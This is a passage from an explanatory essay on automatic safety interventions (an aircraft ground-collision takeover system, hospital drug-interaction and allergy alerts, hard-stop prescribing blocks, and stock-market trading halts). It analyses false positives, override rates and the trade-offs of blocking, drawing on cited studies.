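Real dangers are far rarer. LeClair and colleagues give a rate of 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours for private flying. If the system could prevent 26% of those, it would prevent about one fatal accident every 390,000 hours. At two unneeded takeovers an hour, that is nearly 800,000 unneeded takeovers for each fatal accident prevented, so the system would do more harm than good if even one in 400,000 of them caused a fatal crash. Hook and colleagues warn that a takeover during landing or take-off could endanger the aircraft. The true ratio for the whole country is probably lower, though, since Van Nuys has a lot of training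 flights.

To weigh such harm against the benefit, LeClair and colleagues use a risk ratio:

risk ratio = (collisions beyond the system's reach + collisions it fails to prevent + collisions it causes) / collisions without the system.

If 100 collisions would happen without the system and 15 happen with it (10 that it isn't designed to prevent, 2 that it fails to prevent and 3 that it causes), the ratio is 0.15. Any value below 1 means the system reduces collisions. A nuisance takeover that causes no collision doesn't affect the ratio, even though it may determine whether the pilot leaves the system on.

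### Why the civil system would have taken over so often

Hook and colleagues traced the takeovers by plotting flights on a map. The software already ignored threats inside rectangles drawn around known runways. In the March records, this roughly halved the number of takeovers, from 3,482 to 1,819. Most of the rest happened near runways too, and the researchers found several causes:

- Aircraft were often low while still lining up with the runway, just outside the rectangle.
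- Student pilots practised touch-and-go landings, in which the aircraft touches the runway and immediately climbs away to try again. One training flight could trigger the system at the same spot many times.
- Errors in satellite positions made some aircraft appear to have left the runway when they were still on it.
- Some pilots practised emergency landings away from any recorded runway. The researchers judged several of the takeovers on one such flight to be warranted.
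- In fewer than 1% of cases, the recorded altitude was plainly wrong, dropping almost to zero within seconds.

The 34% figure therefore includes some correct takeovers and a few caused by bad data. A safe landing doesn't prove that a takeover would have been unnecessary, since the pilot may have been lucky. Even so, most of the problem comes from ordinary landings, when pilots approach the ground on purpose.

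### Tuning the civil system

Hook and colleagues suggest replacing the rectangles with a set distance from the nearest airstrip, within which the software would never take over. They also want a method that works away from recorded runways, and a filter for impossible data. A wider zone would prevent many unneeded takeovers, but the software would no longer protect a pilot about to hit a hill near the airport. The researchers accept that some loss of protection may be necessary.

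Their simulations suggest that predicting recovery paths more accurately could be another adjustment, with fewer drawbacks. Most recoveries cleared the ground by more than the 50-foot buffer the designers intended, so the software often took over earlier than necessary. This may be partly because several cautious choices add up. In earlier tests, the predicted recovery paths lay below the paths the aircraft actually flew, and the compressed terrain map put the ground about 15 feet too high. More accurate predictions would let the software wait longer and still keep the intended buffer. They could also prevent crashes. The predictions were worst for climbing turns to the left, and 3.4% of those recoveries failed, compared with 1.2% of turns to the right.

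Results from real flights have been better than the computed ones. LeClair and colleagues report that an earlier version of the NASA software had a low nuisance rate on a small aircraft that flew 61.3 hours over 53 flights, including time near airports. At two takeovers an hour, it would have taken over about 120 times. The test crews probably flew fewer repeated practice landings than the students at Van Nuys, and the software could read the aircraft's own sensors instead of relying on estimates. The two versions may also have been tuned differently. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run the current version on training aircraft without letting it take control, and record when it would have done so.

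## Drug-safety alerts that clinicians can override

When a doctor orders a drug, hospital prescribing software checks it against the patient's other drugs and recorded allergies. If the software finds a problem, it usually shows a warning that the doctor can dismiss with a click or two. False positives can do harm even though, unlike a mistaken takeover in an aircraft, they delay the order by only a few seconds when dismissed. Hospitals show so many of these warnings that clinicians often stop reading them, and clinicians sometimes obey a warning they should have ignored.

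### How a drug table becomes an alert

The software relies on tables that hospitals often buy from specialist companies. Each entry in an interaction table lists two drugs, the harm they can cause together and a severity level. When a clinician enters or signs an order, the software looks up the new drug paired with each drug the patient is already taking. If it finds a pair at or above the severity level the hospital has chosen, it pauses the order and shows an alert. The clinician can then cancel the order, change it or override the alert, sometimes after picking a reason from a menu.

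Allergy checks match drugs more loosely. The system at the University of Alabama at Birmingham's hospital warns about the recorded allergen, other drugs in the same class, and drugs in the same broader allergen group, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026). A recorded allergy to morphine triggers an alert for codeine, and one to the antibiotic Bactrim triggers an alert for furosemide, a diuretic. In 2023, only 9.7% of the hospital's allergy alerts were for the recorded allergen itself.

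These rules are proxy checks, because two drugs may be dangerous together only for some patients at some doses, and a rule that compares only drug names can't separate those patients from the rest. Biady, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts*, showed 20 doctors and pharmacists the most frequent interaction alerts from an Australian teaching hospital. The clinicians wanted to know the dose, how often the patient would take the drug, and whether it was a tablet, an inhaler or an infusion. They also wanted to see test results and to know whether the patient had already tolerated the combination.

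Timing also causes false positives. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examines the most severe class of interaction alerts at a large teaching hospital. Nearly half of those alerts were for two types of blood thinner prescribed together. Doctors often stop one blood thinner as they start another, and software that still counts the first as active will warn about a combination the patient never takes.

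### Override rates

In 2023, staff at a hospital in Hamilton, Ontario, received 850,672 medication alerts, about 2,300 a day, and overrode 98% of them. Schneider, Punjani and colleagues (2026) report this in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research*, a study of whether the hospital's records were reliable enough for research. They checked patients' charts for 65 of the overridden alerts and found 57, all correctly marked as overridden. Pharmacists saw the largest share of the alerts, so some were probably repeats of ones a doctor had already dismissed.

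Most published rates are lower. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) calculated an average override rate of 79.8% across studies of interaction alerts, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System* reports that physicians in one emergency department overrode 63.8% of 102,887 medication alerts. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports a rate of 60% in primary-care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals, which had already removed many low-value warnings.

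The Alabama data suggest that clinicians hardly distinguished between alerts, so a 98% override rate does not prove that 98% of the alerts were wrong. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of the hospital's 101,492 allergy alerts, including 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening and 98.9% of those where it was not. The rate was also nearly the same for patients who had received the drug before (98.9%) and patients with no record of having received it (98.8%). Doctors told the researchers that they often expect a false alarm and pick a meaningless reason for the override, such as the default.

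Some overrides are sensible responses to correct alerts. In Alabama, 42.8% of the recorded reasons for overriding were "Interaction noted, will take precautions". If the alert prompted those precautions, it was useful, but it still counts as overridden.

Physicians may also follow irrelevant alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined 382 alerts for 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode. Reviewers considered only 28 clinically relevant, but physicians had not overridden 182, so at least 154 of those 182 were irrelevant. If a physician changed a good prescription in response to one of them, the patient lost a treatment.

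### Reviews of individual overrides

Researchers have to read the patient's chart to learn whether an override was right. Masud and colleagues cite a study in which inappropriate overrides carried about six times the risk of harm of appropriate ones. The study covered 2,448 overrides in six intensive-care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston in 2016 and 2017. Two pharmacists judged each override against criteria drawn from guidelines and clinical experience, and considered 81.6% appropriate. Other reviewers, who didn't know those verdicts, then looked for harm from the drugs involved. They found 16.5 harmful events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones.

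The sixfold difference probably overstates how much harm the inappropriate overrides caused. Of the 56 events, 52 were only possibly due to the drug. In 36 of them, the harm was a lengthened QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical cycle that can lead to a dangerous rhythm. The pharmacists considered the patient's earlier QT interval when judging each override. Patients who were already close to the danger level were therefore more likely both to have an override judged inappropriate and to have an event, regardless of the drug's effect.

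The same rates imply that roughly 43 of the 56 events followed overrides that the pharmacists had approved, because those overrides were much more common. An appropriate override can still lead to harm, since a risky drug may be the best choice.

Alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients showed the opposite pattern from the other alerts. Clinicians in the Boston units overrode only 2.3% of them, but the pharmacists judged 18 of the 21 overrides they reviewed to be inappropriate. When an alert is usually right, overriding it is more likely to be a mistake. The override rate alone would suggest that clinicians handled these alerts best.

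Other reviews have also found most overrides appropriate. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* reports that 68.2% were appropriate in a sample from the 62 primary-care clinicians who overrode alerts most often. For maximum-dose warnings in intensive care, almost 90% of overrides were appropriate, according to PSNet's *Evaluation of harm associated with high dose-range clinical decision support overrides*. However, the share of inappropriate overrides ranged from 3.2% to over 90% across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, so no single figure applies to alerts in general. Only five of their 44 studies assessed patient outcomes.

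As with any expert review, these verdicts are least reliable for unusual prescriptions, which none of the studies reports separately.

### Correct warnings that don't apply to the patient

An interaction alert can be accurate about the drugs and still be useless for the patient. Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, rated accuracy and usefulness separately at Erlangen University Hospital in Germany. They recorded every alert the prescribing software had for 160 patients in four departments, one to three days after admission. There were 1,799 alerts, with a median of nine per patient. Pairs of pharmacists then checked all 609 alerts marked severe, plus 38 warnings about duplicate prescriptions.

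The pharmacists judged 535 of the 647 alerts (82.7%) medically correct, but found that only 105 of those mattered for the patient. By that standard, 84% of the alerts they checked were false positives, even though about four fifths of those false positives were medically correct.

For example, the blood-pressure drug candesartan and the diuretic spironolactone can together raise potassium to a dangerous level. The pharmacists accepted that warning as correct but rated it irrelevant if the patient's potassium was normal. That rating may be slightly too strict, because potassium that is normal on the second day in hospital can rise later. The doctor still needs to order tests, although an experienced one would probably do so without a reminder.

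Some of the incorrect alerts came from crude matching. The software gave 28 warnings about potassium for products that contain very little of it, such as a common laxative. Another 22 advised against low-dose aspirin for patients with reduced kidney function. Before these tests, the hospital had switched off 12 of the software's 19 types of check and set three others to appear only on request.

The software also missed many problems. During ward rounds, the hospital's pharmacists recommended 244 changes or precautions for these patients, and 158 (65%) did not come from an alert. Switching the other checks back on might have caught some of these problems, though with even more irrelevant warnings.

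### Alert fatigue

Drug-safety alerts do harm mainly through alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many irrelevant warnings become less attentive to all of them. The time spent dismissing alerts is a small part of the harm. Staff in Hamilton accepted about one alert in 50. If each alert takes five seconds, they spent about four minutes for every one they accepted, which would be worthwhile if even a small fraction of the accepted alerts prevented a serious injury.

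Takizawa, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Physicians’ Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, surveyed doctors and dentists at a Japanese university hospital. Of the 150 respondents who prescribed drugs, 76% found alerts useful and 39% said an alert had helped them prevent a serious error. But 81% said there were too many alerts, and 55% said they sometimes dismissed them without reading them. Only a quarter of those invited took part, and people annoyed by alerts may have been more likely to answer.

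The researchers also searched Japan's national database of medical incidents for 2019 to 2021 and found 13 reports in which someone had bypassed an alert. These reports show that ignored alerts contribute to incidents, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because most incidents never reach such a database.

Clinicians describe how they get used to dismissing alerts. An anaesthetist told Biady and colleagues that a standard combination of anti-sickness drugs triggered QT warnings almost every day, and that the team "just click past". A pharmacist said that seeing "Major" on every alert made the label seem less important. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* no longer found the alerts tiring, because nobody relied on them. A hospital that waits for complaints could easily miss alerts that clinicians have learned to ignore.

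Proving that the number of alerts causes the inattention is harder, because adding poor alerts raises the override rate even if clinicians read every one as carefully as before. At Sanford Health, an American hospital group, clinicians were more likely to override alerts for patients who had triggered more of them. Massmann, Petry and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, found that this link disappeared once they accounted for other factors, including whether the patient had taken the drug before. In the emergency-department study, clinicians still treated alerts differently depending on the patient, overriding 57% for the most severely ill and 69% for the least ill.

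If fatigue is real, a hospital can catch more errors by deleting alerts, even some valid ones. In an invented example, 160 of 1,000 alerts are relevant and clinicians read half of all alerts, so they read 80 relevant ones. The hospital deletes 600 alerts, including 10 relevant ones by mistake. If clinicians now read 70% of what remains, they read 105 relevant alerts. If they still read only half, they read 75, and the hospital has made things slightly worse. In general, deleting alerts helps if

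(1 − s) × a₂ > a₁,

where s is the share of relevant alerts lost, and a₁ and a₂ are the shares that clinicians read before and after. The ground-collision system for fighter jets involves a similar trade-off, since its designers accept some missed crashes so that pilots will leave it switched on. Most hospital studies count the deleted alerts but don't measure a₂.

### Finding the worst alerts

Alerts can still do some good, so hospitals try to retune them instead of switching them all off. In *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 69 studies, 58 of which reported better prescribing. Only about ten measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit. Most of the 69 studies had weak designs.

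A hospital can start with the few alerts that clinicians override most often. In *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025) found that 11 of about 1,500 pop-up alerts at the Mayo Clinic accounted for nearly half of the overrides counted over six months. The count excluded drug-interaction and allergy alerts, but the same method should work for those.

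The researchers showed the worst alerts to a panel of more than 30 specialists. Staff overrode one alert, a reminder to verify a new patient's medicines, about 300,000 times, or 99% of the times it appeared. It appeared whenever a doctor opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished checking it, so the doctor could do little except dismiss the alert. Another, about suicide risk, relied on old diagnoses in the patient's record instead of the reason for admission. The panel traced four others to legal or documentation requirements, which a hospital can't simply drop.

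An alert about infection precautions became a problem in April 2023 because the Mayo Clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks and the alert no longer fitted practice. Its programming hadn't changed and had no logical errors. A hospital that tests each alert only when introducing it would miss this kind of fault. Al Wahsh and colleagues measured overrides but not patient harm.

### Severity levels and shorter lists

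The simplest adjustment is to show only alerts above a chosen severity. At Erlangen, showing only severe alerts would have cut the number from 1,799 to 609, but the pharmacists found that most of the severe ones were irrelevant too. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 "very severe" alerts. When pharmacists reviewed some of those overrides, they recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. Neither study measured harm to patients.

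Severity levels don't work well alone because they describe how bad the harm would be, not how likely it is. A pharmacist interviewed by Biady and colleagues asked for that likelihood, saying, "Is it major for one in a hundred people, one in a thousand?"

Experts can instead keep only the combinations in the table that matter in a particular setting. Researchers led by Amsterdam UMC tested this in nine Dutch intensive-care units, using a list of combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. The units switched to the new alerts one at a time in random order, so the researchers could separate the alerts' effect from changes over time. HealthManagement's *Computerised decision support alerts for high risk drug combinations* reports that the number of high-risk combinations given to patients fell by 12%. Healthcare in Europe's *Reducing high-risk drug combinations in the ICU* adds that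 monitoring improved when staff couldn't avoid a combination, and that patients spent less time in intensive care.

This is the best evidence that a shorter list can make patients safer, because the trial was randomized and included a patient outcome. Length of stay is an indirect measure of drug harm, though. Only five of the nine units had interaction alerts before the trial. The other four went from no alerts to a few, so part of the 12% may come from adding alerts rather than removing them.

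Takizawa and colleagues studied the removal of two types of alert at their hospital, which spared doctors about 13,000 interruptions a month. One type appeared whenever a doctor prescribed a drug classed as powerful, and required no action. After the hospital removed this alert, the share of prescriptions containing such drugs began to fall slightly, so there was no sign that the alert had been limiting their use.

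The other type appeared on prescriptions for seven or more drugs, mainly because the government pays hospitals less for these. After the alert was removed, the share of such prescriptions rose by about half a percentage point. This small increase was statistically significant, although the paper's abstract says prescribing did not change significantly. The alert may have been preventing a few unnecessary prescriptions. The researchers observed no harm to patients, but their formal analysis covered only prescribing. It also did not test whether doctors read the remaining alerts more carefully.

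### Adding information about the patient

A rule that uses test results can distinguish between patients whom the name-matching rule treats alike. For the Erlangen potassium alerts, the software could check the latest blood test before interrupting the doctor. It could also show no alert when the doctor prescribes the drugs and warn only if potassium later starts to rise. That would avoid most irrelevant alerts and still protect patients whose condition changes, as long as someone keeps ordering the tests.

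Brigham and Women's Hospital did the reverse in 2015, though not as an experiment. It replaced its own prescribing software, whose alerts staff had refined over many years, with a commercial system. Alerts rose about fivefold, and clinicians overrode some types much more often. Half of the kidney-related overrides in the intensive-care study were for potassium, magnesium and similar supplements, which the old system gave no warnings about. This comparison covers only alerts and overrides, so it can't show whether the old system protected patients better.

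Massmann and colleagues studied a more specific alert at Sanford Health. Some variants of the gene CYP2C9 slow the breakdown of ibuprofen and several related painkillers, which can then build up and cause side effects. The software warns only about patients whose genetic tests show such a variant. Clinicians accepted 62.6% of 2,361 alerts, a far higher share than in Hamilton or Alabama.

The acceptance rate depended mostly on whether the patient had taken such a painkiller before. Clinicians accepted 96.1% of alerts for first-time users and 70.8% where the last prescription was more than 409 days old, but only 25.1% where it was more recent. The researchers suggest considering past prescriptions when deciding whether to show the alert. This would reduce overrides, but recent users may include the patients who most need the warning, because serious side effects such as stomach bleeding are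 mainly a danger of long-term use at high doses.

Accepting an alert may also leave a patient in pain. In 43% of responses, clinicians removed the painkiller and ordered nothing in its place, though some of those patients may not have needed it. The researchers recorded what clinicians did but did not measure pain or side effects.

### Allergy alerts for drugs the patient has tolerated

An old allergy record may be mistaken, or may describe nausea instead of a true allergy. If the patient has since taken the drug safely, the hospital could stop showing the alert. Masud and colleagues calculated how many of the Alabama alerts this might remove. In 70%, the patient had already received the drug at some point. In 52%, the patient had received it after someone recorded the allergy, which is better evidence of tolerance.

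The researchers haven't tested the change or measured its effect on patients. Their data show that the hospital gave the drug, but not whether the patient reacted to it. Some drugs, including the antibiotic vancomycin, can cause a reaction even in someone who tolerated them before. Masud and colleagues propose exempting these drugs from the change and searching doctors' notes for past reactions. They also suggest showing evidence of tolerance beside the order without interrupting the doctor. Suppressing all of the 70% would still leave about 30,000 alerts a year, and clinicians overrode 98.8% of those. The change would help catch errors only if clinicians paid more attention to alerts when there were fewer of them.

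Removing one common allergy alert had a large effect on treatment. Many systems warn against cephalosporins, a family of antibiotics, for patients with a recorded penicillin allergy, although the risk of reacting to both is low. *Association Between Removal of a Warning Against Cephalosporin Use* compares prescribing before and after one site removed the warning, using another site and patients without the allergy as controls. The odds that a patient with a penicillin allergy received a cephalosporin rose by 47%. Cephalosporins rose from 14.2% to 21.1% of these patients' oral antibiotic courses.

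Doctors had always been able to dismiss the penicillin-cephalosporin allergy alert, but it had evidently led many of them to prescribe other drugs. Russell, Krekel and colleagues (2023), in *Suppressing the Penicillin-Cephalosporin Allergy Cross-Reactivity Alert*, link those alternatives to higher death rates, more hospital infections, antibiotic resistance and longer stays. However, the 47% measures only a change in prescribing, and patients who avoid penicillin may differ in other ways that affect their health.

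Other hospitals have made similar changes. In 2021, the American hospital group BJC stopped showing the alert for patients whose recorded reaction was not serious, which keeps the warning where a mistake would be most dangerous. Montefiore in New York removed it in June 2024, according to *Evaluating the Impact of Penicillin Allergy Cross-Reactivity Alert Removal on Antibiotic Prescribing* (Miller, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The override rate counts only the alerts that doctors ignored, so it leaves out patients who missed out on a better antibiotic because their doctors followed the alert.

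## Prescribing blocks that clinicians cannot easily override

If clinicians dismiss nearly every warning, a hospital can replace the important ones with hard stops, which clinicians can't click past. This keeps them from dismissing those warnings out of habit, but a false positive then blocks a correct order and may leave the patient waiting days for a drug.

### A block on two drugs in Philadelphia

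The best evidence on hard stops comes from a randomized trial that began in August 2006 at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. It concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic often sold as Bactrim, which together make bleeding much more likely. Brian Strom, who led the trial, told Penn Medicine that this was one of the "very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter", so it was a better candidate for a hard stop than most pairs in an interaction table.

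Pharmacists at the main hospital already phoned clinicians who ordered the two drugs together, but some went ahead anyway. Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*, describe how the researchers randomly assigned 1,971 clinicians, nearly all of them doctors in training, to a new block (985) or the usual phone calls (986).

The block displayed a pop-up message that the software could not process the order and that the combination was "completely prohibited" unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could lift the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was meant to prevent Pneumocystis pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly threatens people with weak immune systems. They used the second option only seven times. The researchers called the block a "nearly hard stop" because exceptions were possible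 but deliberately inconvenient.

The researchers counted a response as desirable if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. For the control group, they counted the orders that would have triggered the block.

| | Block | Phone calls |
|---|---|---|
| Patients involved | 52 | 44 |
| Alerts, shown or hypothetical | 194 | 148 |
| Drug not reordered within ten minutes | 111 (57.2%) | 20 (13.5%) |
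| Drug reordered within ten minutes | 83 (42.8%) | 128 (86.5%) |

The block halved the share of drugs that clinicians reordered. Strom and Schinnar say that clinicians with the block were 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure is the reduction in the odds. The odds of reordering were 83 to 111 with the block and 128 to 20 without it, and the first is about 12% of the second. When an event is as common as reordering was, a change in odds looks much larger than the change in how often the event happens.

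The effect was strongest in the first three months and then steadily weakened, although the two groups still differed at the end. The study measured compliance over only ten minutes, so a clinician who reordered the drug after fifteen minutes would count as having complied. The researchers did not establish how many patients bled because they received both drugs.

### Four delayed treatments

Each month the researchers looked for patients whose treatment had suffered because of the block. They found four:

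- One patient received the antibiotic three days late.
- A critically ill patient did not receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment when it was appropriate.
- Two patients received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, but the university's ethics board considered the delays serious enough to end the trial after about six months. The board had originally been so sure the block would work that it doubted whether the researchers could ethically withhold it from the control group, and it approved the trial only with the monthly checks in place. Without those checks, the researchers might have reported only a fourfold increase in desirable responses.

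Because clinicians could not easily ignore the block, it changed prescribing but also delayed treatment. Apart from the Pneumocystis exception, the rule checked only the names of the two drugs, so it treated patients who could easily take another antibiotic the same as those who could not. An ordinary warning relies on the clinician to tell these patients apart. With the block, that distinction depended on a phone call, and four patients did not get the right treatment in time.

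The wording of the message may have contributed to the four treatment delays, two of which involved warfarin. The message offered an exception for patients who urgently needed the antibiotic but none for those who urgently needed warfarin. It told clinicians ordering warfarin to stop the antibiotic first.

It is hard to say whether the board was right to stop the trial, and Strom and Schinnar themselves consider it unclear whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Researchers can see a delayed treatment in a single patient's record, but they can detect prevented bleeds only by comparing groups, and 96 patients are too few for that.

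The results allow a very rough estimate of whether the block did more good than harm. The share of drugs not reordered was about 44 percentage points higher with the block. If the same difference applied to patients, the block stopped or postponed the combination for about 23 of the 52. Four of those patients needed the treatment, so about 19 may have been better off. On these numbers, the block was worthwhile if the average delay did less than about five times the harm that the average avoided combination would have done. However, some of the 19 may also have needed both drugs, or received both later.

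After the trial, the hospitals went back to phone calls from pharmacists. Strom told Penn Medicine that about 300 patients a year still received both drugs, and that this was sometimes justified, for instance in patients with HIV.

### Benefits and workarounds in other hospitals

Most other studies of hard stops report improvements. A 2018 review by Powers and colleagues at Yale covered 32 articles, and TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes its findings. Process measures, such as whether clinicians completed a required step, improved in 88% of the studies that reported them. Outcomes improved in 79%. (The article swaps these two percentages.)

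Fifteen studies measured how hospitals delivered care, including costs and unnecessary scans, and 11 of them found an improvement. Only half of the studies that measured patients' health found one, such as fewer blood clots in injured patients or fewer hypersensitivity reactions to drugs.

Four studies compared hard stops with alerts that clinicians could dismiss. Hard stops worked better in three of them, and the two worked equally well in the fourth, which looked at renewing orders for physical restraints. None of the four compared how often patients were harmed, so they can't show whether hard stops kept patients safer than dismissible alerts did.

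Of ten studies that asked how users felt about hard stops, three found poor acceptance and described workarounds:

- One hospital required doctors to state the purpose of chemotherapy in a note template. Doctors avoided the template, and the hospital recorded the purpose no more often than before.
- In another study, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the level that triggered the block.
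- Doctors who had to complete a pain assessment chose the fastest route through the form, even when this produced inaccurate or contradictory records.

False data may do more damage than the original problem, because other clinicians and safety checks rely on the same records. A hospital that measures only how often its hard stop fires would probably mistake the second workaround for success, since fewer orders would cross the threshold. Hospitals where users accepted the block more readily credited involving them, revising the block several times and responding quickly to complaints. One thought it helped that its block rarely appeared.

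Later reviews give little reason to assume that stronger alerts help patients. In the review by Bell and colleagues, the studies that found no benefit to patients include the Philadelphia trial and one that recorded more infections after surgery, though at a rate its researchers considered acceptable. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) reviewed drug-interaction alerts and found no significant improvement in outcomes that matter to patients. They were surprised by how little high-quality research there was.

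### Three levels of force in Shanghai

An eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai uses reminders, warnings and mandatory alerts. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed the hospital's outpatient and emergency prescriptions for 2024. The software checked about 2.6 million prescriptions against rules drawn from package inserts, guidelines, expert consensus and past prescriptions, and flagged 123,914 of them. The study counted a prescription as intercepted if the hospital did not issue it after the review.

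| Level | What the doctor has to do | Flagged | Intercepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 517 (0.99%) |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 37,039 (54.2%) |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 3,321 (96.91%) |

These percentages measure how hard each alert level is to get past, not how often the alerts were right. If the hospital put a mandatory alert on randomly chosen prescriptions, it would probably intercept about 97% of those too. Tang and colleagues left the alert level out of their main statistical model because including it would have been circular.

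The main result, a rise in the share of "rational" prescriptions from 95.23% to 96.79%, has a similar problem. A prescription counts as irrational if the software flags it, so removing flagged prescriptions raises the share even if the flags are wrong. The researchers acknowledge that they had no independent standard for judging accuracy and did not measure patient outcomes.

When a doctor gives a reason for keeping a prescription despite a warning, the software sends the prescription to a hospital pharmacist if one is online. Pharmacists ruled on 1,089 of these prescriptions and approved 868, or about 80%, so they judged that most of these warnings should not have stopped the prescription. The 80% can't be applied to all 68,341 warnings, because pharmacists saw only cases where a doctor had insisted, and doctors presumably insist more often when they are right.

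The alert level also matters for unconventional treatment. About a third of all flags, 40,674, were for an "inappropriate indication", meaning that the drug didn't match the recorded condition. The hospital had downgraded these to reminders and intercepted only 693 of the prescriptions. If the alerts had been mandatory, with the same interception rate as other mandatory alerts, the hospital would have stopped about 39,000. Some of those flags probably reflected prescribing mistakes or careless records. Others may have been for sound uses of a drug that the package inserts and guidelines did not yet include, and the software would flag a better new treatment for the same reason.

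A mistake in one rule shows that interception rates are a poor measure of whether the rules are correct. Children aged 3 to 11 should receive one spray of a common nasal steroid in each nostril. The ordering software defaulted to two sprays per nostril, but the review software read the two as the total for both nostrils, so it let double doses through and flagged only two to four prescriptions a month. Pharmacists corrected the rule in April 2024, and in May it flagged 3,022. The hospital's overall interception rate rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, largely because doctors readily corrected this error. If the mismatch had gone the other way, the review software would have flagged correct doses, and a mandatory alert would have stopped nearly all of them.

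### Which orders deserve a hard stop

Tang and colleagues recommend mandatory alerts for contraindications (situations in which a patient should not take a drug), warnings for doses and frequencies, and reminders for low-risk categories such as indications. This seems a sensible starting point, but the Philadelphia trial shows that even a well-established danger has exceptions. The seriousness of the harm alone doesn't justify a hard stop. The hospital also has to consider how often patients need the order anyway and what they lose by waiting.

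A hospital should block an order only if its chance of harm exceeds B/(B + H), where H is the harm avoided by blocking a harmful order and B is the loss from a mistaken block. Suppose H is 1,000. If a mistaken block delays treatment by two days and B is 100, the threshold is about 9%. If a clinician can get an exception in five minutes and B falls to 5, the threshold drops to about 0.5%. A hospital with fast exceptions can therefore justify hard stops on many more orders. However, if getting an exception takes no thought, clinicians will click past the hard stop as they would a warning.

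The best candidates for these blocks are orders with only one legitimate reason, which the prescriber already knows. ISMP, an American organization for medication safety, recommends such a block for methotrexate tablets. People with arthritis take this drug once a week, and an accidental daily dose can kill them, but some cancer treatments require it daily. The ordering software should therefore default to a weekly dose and hold any daily order until someone verifies a suitable cancer diagnosis. The Pneumocystis exception in Philadelphia worked the same way, but it covered only one of the reasons for prescribing the antibiotic and none of the reasons for prescribing warfarin.

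### How to grant exceptions

An exception to a block has to be granted before the wait harms the patient. An urgent infection may need one within the hour, while a routine repeat prescription can often wait until the next day. In Philadelphia, treatments that the researchers judged necessary were delayed by one to three days, which was much too long, even though a phone call takes only minutes. A hospital therefore has to plan for cases where nobody calls.

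The Philadelphia system kept an order blocked until the clinician acted, whereas the Shanghai system lets a prescription under a warning go ahead if the pharmacist doesn't respond within 30 seconds. Pharmacists missed that deadline in 295 of 1,384 reviews, or about one in five, so waiting for their answer would have held up many prescriptions. Releasing an order after 30 seconds would be reckless for a drug that could kill with one dose. For interactions that build up over several days, a hospital could release the first dose while a pharmacist reviews the rest, and alert a second person if a blocked order is still unresolved after a few hours. None of these studies tested either idea.

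Hospitals also differ in who may lift a block. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety*, a literature review, mentions consulting a pharmacist or a medical specialist. A pharmacist can usually judge better whether two drugs are dangerous together, while the treating doctor usually knows better how badly the patient needs them. At the Shanghai hospital, the doctor makes the final decision after a warning. Doctors rejected 60 of the pharmacists' 220 disapprovals, and the hospital issued 58 of those 60 prescriptions. The hospital's mandatory alerts have no such procedure, so doctors have to change the prescription even when they are right.

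For an unusual treatment, a specialist in the patient's disease is probably better placed to approve an exception than a general pharmacist, who may rely on the same guidelines as the software. ISMP's *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023) recommends involving both doctors and pharmacists in deciding on hard stops, so that staff have less reason to work around them. The two groups could also review the exceptions every month. If staff keep granting exceptions for the same reason, the hospital can add that reason to the rule so that later patients don't have to wait for a phone call.

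## Trading halts and price limits

When a stock exchange halts trading, the halt applies to everyone, whatever their reasons for buying or selling. An investor cannot ask for an exception, as a doctor can by phoning a pharmacist about a mistaken prescribing block. US exchanges halt trading automatically in two ways. Price bands limit how far a single security's price can move within a few minutes, and market-wide halts stop all stock trading when the S&P 500 index falls sharply in one day.

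Both rules took their present form after the "Flash Crash" of 6 May 2010. According to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by exchanges and trading firms, the Dow Jones index of large companies fell about 9% that afternoon and rebounded within minutes. Some securities traded at one cent. The market-wide rule at the time halted trading only after a 10% fall, so trading continued.

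### Price bands on single securities

The exchanges call the bands "limit up-limit down", or LULD. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes how they work:

1. A central computer calculates a reference price, which is the average price of trades over the past five minutes. It updates this price at most every 30 seconds, and only if the average has moved by at least 1%.
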